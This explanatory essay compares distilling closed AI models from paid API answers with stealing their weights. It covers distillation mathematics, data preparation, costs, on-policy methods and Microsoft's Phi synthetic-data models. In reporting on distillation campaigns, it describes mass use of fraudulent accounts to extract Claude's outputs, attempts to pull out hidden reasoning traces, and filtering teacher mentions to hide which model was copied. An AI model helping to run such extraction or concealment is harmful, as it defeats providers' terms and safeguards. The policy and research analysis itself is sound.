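# Distilling closed AI models as a substitute for stealing their weights

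## Two ways to copy a closed model: its weights or its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. They can also do it with a competitor's model, by paying for its answers as any customer would and training on them. The strongest language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, belong to a few American companies that sell answers and keep the models private. A rival that cannot build an equally strong model can copy one either by stealing the file that contains its weights or by distilling it from its answers, which requires no access to the file.

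In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China and other foreign entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Defense One (2026) reported. Most of the public argument since then has been about who did it and how much it helped them. For anyone deciding how heavily to guard a model's weights, it also matters whether distillation makes stealing them unnecessary.

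### Weights, tokens and the API

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. To produce text, a computer first splits the user's words into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a long word, or a comma. It runs the tokens through the weights to get a probability for every token that could come next, uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Qwen2.5, the Chinese model family used in the experiments of *How to catch a distilled model* (2026), has a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, so each step produces 151,643 probabilities, but the reader sees only the token that was picked.

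The list of weights is long but manageable. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, estimates that a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, depending on the precision of each number. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is somewhat smaller than that estimate implies. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per number. That fits on an ordinary external drive. Running the model takes much more hardware. Moonshot recommends a machine with at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*.

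Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) lets anyone have a copy free of charge, weights included. Chinese companies release many such models, but others do too. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the full recipe for its training data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished weights but has to guess at much of how the developer produced them, as would someone who stole a closed model's weights.

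A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Customers use it through an app or, from their own programs, through an API (application programming interface), which takes a prompt and returns text at a price per token. In an example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers, a program asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 and gets back two blocks of text. One contains a few terse lines of working (1071 divided by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, and so on down to 21), and the other contains the answer, written out for a reader.

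Those lines of working are less than they seem. Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer: step-by-step text in which they try approaches, check results and drop what fails. What Anthropic returns is a summary of the trace, which a different model writes, and on its newer models the default is to return nothing readable at all. No setting gives the customer the raw trace, although the customer pays for every token of it. So the buyer of an answer gets the answer, perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and neither the weights nor the full set of probabilities behind each token. (Brundage mentions that badly designed APIs have sometimes let outsiders recover parts of the weights themselves, a flaw that he thinks engineers can fix.)

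### How training works

The weights start out as roughly random numbers, and developers give them useful values in phases. Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computing. The model trains on an enormous amount of text, including much of the public internet, and its weights change to make it better at predicting the next token. After enough sentences about France, for example, it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. Anthropic notes in its documentation that such models have no special skill at answering questions or following instructions. If a user asks one a question, it may well continue with more questions, because exam papers and similar texts list one question after another.

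Developers fix that in post-training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good work. A developer might collect ten thousand algebra problems, each with a tutor's worked solution, and train the model to write similar solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones. It might write fifty versions of a program, which a computer then tests, and training shifts the weights toward whatever produced the versions that passed. A model that has learned more from pretraining and SFT solves more of the RL problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

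Bought answers fit most naturally into SFT, where a stronger model's answer is another example of good work, perhaps cheaper than the tutor's. CNAS also describes uses for them in the other phases.

### The thief and the distiller

Suppose two companies want the same closed model, and one steals the weights by bribing an employee or breaking in. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, told senators that a leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which makes smuggling them out difficult but possible (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). With enough chips and the software to run the model, the thief gets the same quality of answer without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner estimates training costs. It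 can also alter the model and build on it.

The other company opens accounts, writes prompts that call on the skills it wants, sends them by the thousand or the million, and saves each prompt with its answer. It throws out the bad ones and trains a model on the rest, using either a model it pretrained itself or an open-weight one it downloaded. The resulting model has different weights from the closed model and very likely a different size and design, but it performs more like the closed model than it did before on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Toner stresses that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training, but not take a model wholesale.

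A company that distills a closed model seriously buys a large number of its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all from Moonshot and MiniMax. Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 with a supervised fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, thought that amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not think it was a crucial factor in how good the Chinese models were.

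Distilling a closed model is something like a restaurant owner training a cook to copy a rival's famous dish, by tasting and correction, until the copy is hard to tell from the original. Whether the cook can then make anything else on the rival's menu depends mostly on what the cook knew before. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, offers newcomers a similar comparison, in which the owner orders the dish hundreds of times until the ingredients and method become clear. That overstates what distillation reveals, because the distiller never works out the recipe.

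### What output distillation is not

People often run output distillation together with three other things.

People most often confuse distillation with stealing weights, and politicians encourage this. In April 2026, for example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. But Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller does not break into the developer's systems or download weights or source code, and the model remains a black box. Whether the law should still count distillation as theft is a separate question. American developers have spent heavily on protecting their weights from intruders and disloyal staff, but CNAS observes that distillation bypasses these protections because it doesn't require access to the weights.

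Stealing training methods is different from copying a model's weights or its answers. Toner uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for a laboratory's private knowledge of how to design a model, in what order to train it, and which tricks work. Such a secret may fit in a single sentence. It can leave in an email or with a researcher who changes jobs, and in 2023 an intruder got some of OpenAI's by reading its internal communication channels. A company that acquires one has a better idea of how to make a model, but still has to supply the data and chips to make it. A distiller is in nearly the opposite position, with many finished answers but no account of the method that made them possible. In Toner's scheme, which also covers the theft of chip designs, distillation belongs with the theft of training data, if it is theft at all.

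Developers also legitimately distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Toner gives Google's Gemini Flash models as an example, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories do this routinely. A developer distilling its own model works under much better conditions than an outsider. Because Google has the weights of the large Gemini models, it can train the small model to match the large model's probabilities for every possible next token. This is classical knowledge distillation, which three Google researchers described in 2015. Lambert notes that an outsider cannot do this because APIs do not provide the necessary information. The developer can also read its own models' full reasoning traces and distill from a model it has never sold access to. A good Flash model is therefore weak evidence of what a competitor could recover through paid API access.

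### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that a rival who can get close enough to a closed model by training on bought answers has little reason to steal its weights. Brundage, who wants developers to guard their most capable weights far more heavily, raised this as an objection to his own position. He replied briefly that people sometimes overstate what distillation achieves, and that in some cases an attacker will probably still want the weights themselves. A commenter under *How to catch a distilled model* accepted the claim outright, seeing no practical or moral difference between selling tokens and selling weights "other than a four month lag". Mozilla puts open-weight models a little over four months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task they can handle. That figure covers open models regardless of how they were made, so it does not show that distillation made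 the gap that small.

Those who doubt that distillation can substitute for stealing weights say that it misses three things. The first is the teacher's hidden reasoning. The student learns from answers and at best a summary of the reasoning behind them, unless the distiller can extract the full trace, which Anthropic accuses Moonshot of trying to do. The second is any model that the distiller cannot query. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved customers, according to its *Migration guide*, and Lambert writes that the leading laboratories keep some models for internal use, partly to generate training data. An intruder in the right part of the network could copy such a model's weights, even though its answers are not for sale on the open market. The third is full performance. The White House office that accused China of industrial-scale distillation wrote in the same memo that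 the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". How far short they fall is in dispute, and Wildeford and Bearman, who call for sanctions on the companies responsible, concede that it is unclear how much capability passes from teacher to student.

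## How a model is trained on another model's answers

Classical knowledge distillation needs the model's output probabilities, which a closed API does not supply, so people who distill closed models use an approximation that works from text alone.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one that needed little enough computation to serve many users. They noticed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers contain information. For example, an image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot. A student network that learns to reproduce these relative probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it cannot learn from the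 label "BMW" alone.

A network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible output. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that very unlikely outputs get enough probability to influence training. Hinton and colleagues run the teacher and the student at the same high temperature and train the student to minimise a weighted average of two losses:

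$$L=(1-\lambda)\,T^2\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\Bigr)+\lambda\,\bigl(-\log q_c^{(1)}\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $q_c^{(1)}$ is the student's probability for the correct answer $c$ at temperature 1. The sum in brackets is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The last term is the ordinary training loss on the correct answer, and it generally worked best with a small weight $\lambda$. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a high temperature, which weakens the signal from the teacher's probabilities by roughly that amount.

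In a simple example, a language has only three tokens, the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the student model gives Canberra and Sydney about equal probability.

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teacher's logit | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probability, T = 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Student's logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
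| Student's probability, T = 1 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Student's probability, T = 2 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% |

At T = 2 the cross-entropy is 0.897, and it would be 0.714 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the student's probability for that answer and the teacher's. The student's probability for Canberra is 28 percentage points too low, so that logit goes up. Its probabilities for Sydney and banana are 16 and 12 points too high, so those logits go down. After training, the student gives Sydney, the more plausible mistake, a higher probability than banana.

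Suppose the API returns only the word "Canberra". At the normal temperature, the student's probability for Canberra is 53 percentage points too low compared with that answer, while Sydney's is 47 points too high and banana's is 6 points too high. Training now pushes Sydney down about seven times as hard as banana, only because the student already rated Sydney higher. If the distiller asked repeatedly, Sydney would appear in about one answer in eight. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the full probabilities. But seeing "banana" once would take about 460 answers, even in this example, which covers one position in one sentence and a vocabulary of three tokens.

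An experiment on handwritten digits gives an idea of how much information the missing probabilities can hold. Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the normal way, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. After they corrected one number in the smaller network, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It could do this because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits reflected how much each image looked like a 3.

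In a language model, the same loss applies at every token of a text. Besides the missing probabilities, another obstacle, mentioned in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that the teacher and student may split text into different tokens. Their probabilities then refer to different lists of options, so they can't be matched against each other.

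### From bought answers to a trained student

With only text to work from, the distiller uses the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$L=-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log q(u_j\mid s,u_{<j})$$

The prompt is $s$, the tokens of the teacher's answer are $u_1$ to $u_J$, and $q$ is the student's probability for each token given everything before it. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10. About three quarters of that comes from the last token, which the student was least likely to write itself. This is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, applied to the teacher's text. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a 2016 paper by Kim and Rush. They wanted to match the teacher's probabilities over whole answers, but there were far too many possible answers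 to sum over, so they used one likely answer in place of them all. *SODA* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival method, still describes Kim and Rush's as the dominant way to distill a model such as GPT-5 or Claude.

The loss function can be written in one line, and most of the work goes into preparing the data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) give the best public account of that work in *OpenThoughts*, an academic project that ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. They changed one step of the data preparation at a time, built a set of 31,600 examples for each change, trained the same small Qwen2.5 model on it, and scored the result on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

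They began with the prompts, testing 27 sources for programming questions alone, including online forums, contests and questions written by another model. The best source produced a student 17 points better than the worst, and using the best two sources beat mixing the best sixteen by about five points. They then had a small OpenAI model rate the programming questions for difficulty and kept the hardest. In mathematics and science they kept the questions that drew the longest answers. Selecting questions this way gained four to six points over picking them at random. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written in August 2026, says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building such a dataset.

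Guha and colleagues asked the teacher each question sixteen times and kept all sixteen answers, which enlarged the training set without new questions. Throwing out wrong answers didn't help, though they had expected it to. The student scored 40.0 when they kept only the mathematics answers that a GPT model approved, and 41.6 when they discarded the same share at random. They ended up training on all the answers.

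The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, filtered much more heavily for *Olmo 3* (2025), whose fine-tuning set has about 2.3 million examples. For programming questions, it collected up to sixteen answers each from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. It also removed answers that broke off halfway, repeated themselves, contained too many Chinese characters or mentioned other AI developers. The last filter can help a developer hide which model was the teacher, because phrases that recur in a teacher's text also recur in the student's. Lambert gives this as the reason some Chinese models say they are Claude.

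Finally, the distiller fine-tunes the model on the whole set. The Olmo team made two passes over the set for Olmo 3. The mix of examples still needs care. When the team added examples of following precise instructions to a small trial set, the score on a test of that skill rose from 35.7 to 70.4, but the score on a programming test fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

### What a fine-tuning set costs

These sets have grown quickly. According to Lambert's textbook, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca set had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and the final OpenThoughts set has over a million examples and about 10 billion tokens. Lambert wrote in an August 2026 post that a typical set has around a million prompts.

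Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when it estimated how much text Chinese developers had taken from Claude. At that length, a million exchanges contain 10 to 25 billion tokens. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship when it came out in September 2026, so the set would cost $500,000 to $1.25 million if nearly all of those tokens are output. Prompts of 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million input tokens, would add $10,000. The smaller GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much, so the same set would cost $100,000 to $250,000. According to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing bills, Astra costs half as much for customers willing to wait for their answers in batches, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has the same list price as Astra.

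Following the OpenThoughts recipe exactly, by buying sixteen answers to each of a million questions, would raise the cost to between $8 million and $20 million at Astra's full price. The distiller also pays for hidden reasoning, so only a fraction of 25,000 billed tokens may be text it can train on. Still, a million dollars is small next to Toner's estimate of the cost of training a leading model, and a company can spend it gradually.

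### Cleaning data, grading and setting tasks

A distiller can also use the teacher to process data that the teacher did not write. CNAS describes developers using a strong model to remove duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors from their own training sets. Some also buy text for pretraining. Interconnects describes most distillation as routine processing of this kind, which several companies' models can do and in which a developer uses a great many tokens to refine a few good ones.

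In reinforcement learning, the teacher could grade the student's answers. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but there is no simple way to check a response to a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts from different cultures. Lambert's textbook uses that request to explain rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model writes for one prompt. In this case, there must be exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and the descriptions should be clear and convey some mystery. A grading model scores each of the student's attempts against the rubric, and the score becomes the reward. CNAS argues that a grader must be very capable to judge hard tasks, such as converting an entire codebase to another programming language without breaking the connections between its features.

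Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as such a grader. Lambert doubts that it mattered much. DeepSeek's alleged use was very small, about 150,000 exchanges for all purposes, and according to Interconnects, a live training run was extremely unlikely because the access was spread over so many accounts. Lambert thinks DeepSeek more likely used Claude's grades to start off its own grader or to run a small experiment. Cost supports this view, since grading a 25,000-token attempt at Astra's input price costs 25 cents for the input alone, and reinforcement learning uses millions of attempts.

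Training against a rented or home-made grader can also change the student in unintended ways. Gnani.AI, an Indian company, trained its own grading model. It reports in Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, that optimising against this grader displaced some of the student's other abilities. The company then used distillation to restore 81% of what the student had lost.

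Reinforcement learning also needs tasks and a way to check whether each attempt succeeded, and a strong model can write both. The Olmo 3 team had GPT-4.1 write tests and used them to filter answers, but similar tests can provide the reward when a student model attempts the problems itself. The student's developer still has to run those attempts on its own chips, and buying answers from the stronger model can't replace that computation.

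### Correcting text that the student wrote

A student trained only on the teacher's answers gets no training in how to recover from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026) call this problem exposure bias in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* and note that it still affects most distillation. Once the student writes one odd token, it is continuing a text unlike those the teacher wrote, so it is more likely to err again. Under a classic analysis of imitation learning, the expected total error can grow with the square of the text's length. Lambert's textbook treats that result as an analogy for language models, not a guarantee, but the possibility matters because these models now write thousands of tokens at a time.

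On-policy distillation is a remedy. The student writes the answer, and the teacher scores every token of it. In the notation above, the score for a token $a$ is

$$A=\log p(a)-\log q(a)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $q$ the student's. If the undecided student from the example writes "Sydney", the score is log 0.119 − log 0.468, or −1.37, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. "Canberra" scores +0.63. Thinking Machines Lab compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and imitation to watching a grandmaster whose positions a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation grades each of the beginner's own moves.

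In one of the lab's examples, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a larger Qwen model, gave low scores to the words that began the wrong line of thought. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding words.

The Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on a mathematics competition test, with about a tenth of the compute. From the same starting point, distillation reached 74.4% after about 1,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models whose developers have adopted the method.

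Those developers have their teachers' weights, so they can run the teachers on any text, including the student's. Users of a closed API can't do this. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting task as extracting guidance from the teacher's text that still applies to what the student has just written.

Chi and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a student model using a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student's reward is the discriminator's score, which rises as its answers become harder to distinguish from the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a Qwen2.5 student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 on a set of chat questions graded by GPT-4o, while the teacher scored 51.7. The same student had scored 50.0 before any distillation, only 1.7 points below the teacher, so the test gives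 little evidence of what the student learned from the teacher.

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, tested the idea on long tasks such as programming and web design, where the gap between student and teacher was much wider. The student, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 45.3 before distillation, and the teacher averaged 80.7. The discriminator method raised the student's average to 48.9, but without a warm-up phase of ordinary imitation the average fell to 15.5. They tested five existing text-only methods, including this one, and the best reached 51.2, compared with 54.2 for plain reinforcement learning with no teacher.

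Luo and colleagues' own method reached 59.8. It lets the student ask the teacher questions during a task and keeps the attempts that succeeded with the teacher's advice. Later the student tries the same task alone, and the program computes the student's probabilities for each token twice, once with the earlier successful attempt in its context and once without. The difference between the two replaces the teacher's probabilities. Luo and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, which may have favored their own, but even their best small student closed well under half of the gap.

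### The best model is often not the best teacher

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues compared two open reasoning models as teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several tests, leading by 8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet the students that learned from QwQ-32B scored higher than those that learned from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points when the teacher supplied the programming answers and by 2.6 when it supplied the mathematics answers. Students that took their programming answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 0.5 on the programming tests, against 29.5 with QwQ-32B.

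Thinking Machines Lab saw a milder case with on-policy distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was a slightly better teacher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

The Olmo 3 team found that a teacher's answers can stop helping. After the main fine-tuning, the team trained the model further on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, which scored higher on most tests, and the model got worse. The team concluded that the model was close to the limit of what imitation could teach it. The same answers were still useful when the team paired each with a deliberately worse one and trained the model to prefer the better one. This stage raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on a programming benchmark from 75.8 to 81.9.

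Nobody has a settled explanation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student has not already met in training. The second condition fits what happened to Olmo 3, though that case involved ordinary imitation. Copying the teacher's surface wording may also be part of the explanation. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, the student trained by plain imitation shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the student trained against the discriminator, but scored lower.

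Most of this evidence comes from students with 32 billion parameters or fewer and from teachers with open weights and visible reasoning, so it may not apply to a Chinese developer training a trillion-parameter model on Claude. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, thinks it is still relevant to the argument about Chinese distillation. He reasons that if the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, the usefulness of distillation may not depend on the newest American models, and some open-weight models may simply be easier to learn from. He makes an exception for subjects that are new to the student's developer. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead, a first set of answers from a frontier model would probably be very useful, because no weaker teacher has the necessary skill.

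## Closed-model text in the pretraining of smaller models

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, and text from closed models gets into pretraining data in two ways. Some developers have a strong model write textbooks and exercises, then pretrain a smaller model on them. Nearly all developers also crawl the web, where people have posted a great deal of text written by ChatGPT and its competitors. A developer can therefore train on a closed model's text without having bought any, which makes it harder to prove distillation from a finished model's behavior.

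### Microsoft's Phi models

The best-documented deliberate case is Microsoft's Phi series. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, described the first model, phi-1, which writes short Python programs. They thought most code on the internet makes poor teaching material, because many files depend on other files, do nothing interesting, or bury the interesting part. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. The rest of the training data was six billion tokens of ordinary code, which they selected from 35 billion using a small classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings of 100,000 samples for educational value.

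A model asked repeatedly for a textbook writes much the same one each time. The researchers therefore specified the topic and the intended reader in their prompts and, for exercises, the name of the function to write. They borrowed the idea from an earlier set of generated short stories, in which each prompt listed random words that the story had to include. They kept some details of their method secret for commercial reasons.

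Phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters, and its pretraining took under four days on eight chips. The main test was HumanEval, 164 problems in which the model completes a Python function from a description and a computer checks the result. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of them. GPT-3.5, which wrote the textbooks in Phi-1's training data, solved 47%, and GPT-4 solved 67%. StarCoder, an open model with twelve times as many parameters and about a trillion tokens of training data, solved 33.6%, or about 41% with a more helpful prompt.

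The generated textbooks account for little of that score. Gunasekar and colleagues also trained a version with 350 million parameters, which scored 12.2% when trained on unfiltered code, 17.7% on filtered code, and 20.1% on filtered code plus the textbooks. Fine-tuning on the exercises, a much smaller dataset than the textbooks, raised the score to 45%. The textbooks, which GPT-3.5 wrote, added 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 from filtering and about 25 from fine-tuning.

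The exercises also have the same format as HumanEval problems, so training on them prepared phi-1 for the test. Phi-1 solved 82% of the 71 problems that closely resembled at least one exercise, while StarCoder with the better prompt solved 58%. Of the other 93, phi-1 solved 27% and StarCoder 29%. Resemblance to the exercises explains only part of phi-1's lead, though. When the researchers deleted the 42,500 exercises that most resembled test problems and retrained the model, it still solved 50.6% overall. When they deleted 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises, it solved 45.1%.

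They also had colleagues who had not seen the exercises write 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The paper calls phi-1's score significantly higher, but the lead was one point, compared with 17 on HumanEval. Phi-1 still matched a model twelve times its size, which is a good result but a less surprising one than the HumanEval scores suggest.

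Microsoft then tried the same approach on general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the training data for phi-1.5, which included about 20 billion tokens of new textbook-style text on science, daily life and how people think, generated from a list of 20,000 topics. The only human-written text in the training data was the six billion tokens of code.

Microsoft used the method on a much larger scale for phi-4, released in December 2024. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters whose teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft generated about 400 billion tokens in 50 types of dataset, which matches the top of Lambert's estimate of how much text the three Chinese developers obtained from Claude. At current list prices, generating that much text would cost about $4 million with GPT-6 Sol and about $20 million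 with GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, did this openly, whereas OpenAI's terms of service restrict customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

Almost all of this text started from something a person had written. In one method, a model found a chain of reasoning in a book or scientific paper and turned it into a question and an answer. In another, it took a finished piece of code and wrote an assignment that the code would satisfy. The team also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too vague if none did.

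| Test | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | GPT-4o (teacher) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.1 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 80.4 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 82.6 | 80.4 | 90.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 63.0 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.0 | 10.2 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on the first two tests and trailed it on the other eleven that Abdin and colleagues report. They see the two wins as evidence that their method goes beyond distillation. A student can overtake its teacher in a subject like mathematics because the developer can check and combine the teacher's answers before training on them. If the teacher gets a problem right four times in ten and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer is still the right one. The team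 used such voting to replace missing or doubtful solutions, and tested generated code by running it.

The team also took more care over contamination than the phi-1 researchers had. It tested phi-4 on American high-school mathematics contests held in November 2024, after the team had collected all the training data. Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models, apart from those that write long reasoning traces, so its mathematics score probably doesn't come from seeing the test questions during training.

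### Why a little generated text can replace a lot of web text

Abdin and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to how language models learn. Human writing often makes the next token needlessly hard to predict. For example, someone who has solved a mathematics problem on paper may write the answer in the first line. A model can't predict that answer without doing all the work, so it learns little from the line. In text from a language model, each token was a likely continuation of the earlier ones, so another model can follow the steps in order.

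Generated text also looks more like what a chat model will have to write. If a fact appears only in an argument on a web forum, the pretrained model may associate it with forum posts and be unlikely to produce it in an answer. Rewriting the fact as an explanation makes it easier for the model to use.

Generated text also stays useful when a model trains on it many times. The team trained pairs of models on the same number of tokens. One model in each pair went through a fixed set of generated text four times and the other twelve times, and new web pages made up the rest. The models with twelve passes scored higher on a broad test of academic subjects. In the final mix for phi-4, purely generated text made up 40% of the training tokens, and the model went through it about fourteen times. Rewritten web pages made up another 15%, as did ordinary web pages, which the model saw about once.

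The method is worst at teaching facts. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on generated text alone. It beat the previous Phi model by 12.1 points on HumanEval and 4.9 on competition mathematics, but scored 14.8 points lower on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and made up more false statements. When rewritten web pages supplied half of the training text, the trivia gap shrank to 7.7 points, presumably because the rewritten pages kept some of the facts in the originals. Generated text may explain long division many times without ever mentioning who won a particular by-election. A model can learn to reason from a few hundred billion tokens of well-chosen examples, but it can learn an obscure fact only if its training text includes it.

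That fits phi-4's score of 3.0 on short factual questions, although its later training also discouraged guessing, which may have lowered the score. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points to a similar weakness in the "mini" models that OpenAI distills from its own larger ones, which often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. A rival that buys text for pretraining therefore still needs a large corpus of human writing and a model big enough to remember it, whereas stolen weights would already contain the facts.

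Generated text is also less varied than human text. Phi-1's performance dropped sharply when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes, which are rare in textbooks. Abdin and colleagues found that questions from people were much more effective than questions from a model, and that small errors in the human source material badly damaged the text they generated from it.

### Generated text late in pretraining

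Developers often save generated text for the last part of pretraining, which many call mid-training, because they have much less of it than web text and because what a model sees late tends to affect its final behaviour more. The Phi team trained phi-3 this way, first on filtered web pages and then mostly on generated text. Researchers have since studied how best to produce such text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) covers its use in pretraining runs of trillions of tokens, and *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that generated textbooks work better in mid-training when their material is organised as a whole book.

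The model that writes the text can be small and open-weight. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers took random keywords from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and prompted a pretrained model such as Mistral-7B to write a textbook chapter on each. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed many errors in GPT-3.5's text and expected significant gains from using GPT-4 instead. But a rival that can download good open-weight models needs a closed one less for pretraining text than for the hardest fine-tuning examples.

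Epoch AI notes that the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was one of several parts of the development process, so Epoch AI treats this reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

Microsoft has since taken the opposite approach with a much bigger model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that Microsoft AI pretrained on 30 trillion tokens without deliberately including any text from language models. The developers argue that a model gains capabilities faster by imitation, but that this leaves it less steerable and less robust in the long reinforcement learning that follows. They also trained their model to reason through reinforcement learning without first showing it reasoning traces. It scored 97.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition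 and was roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 across a wide range of tests.

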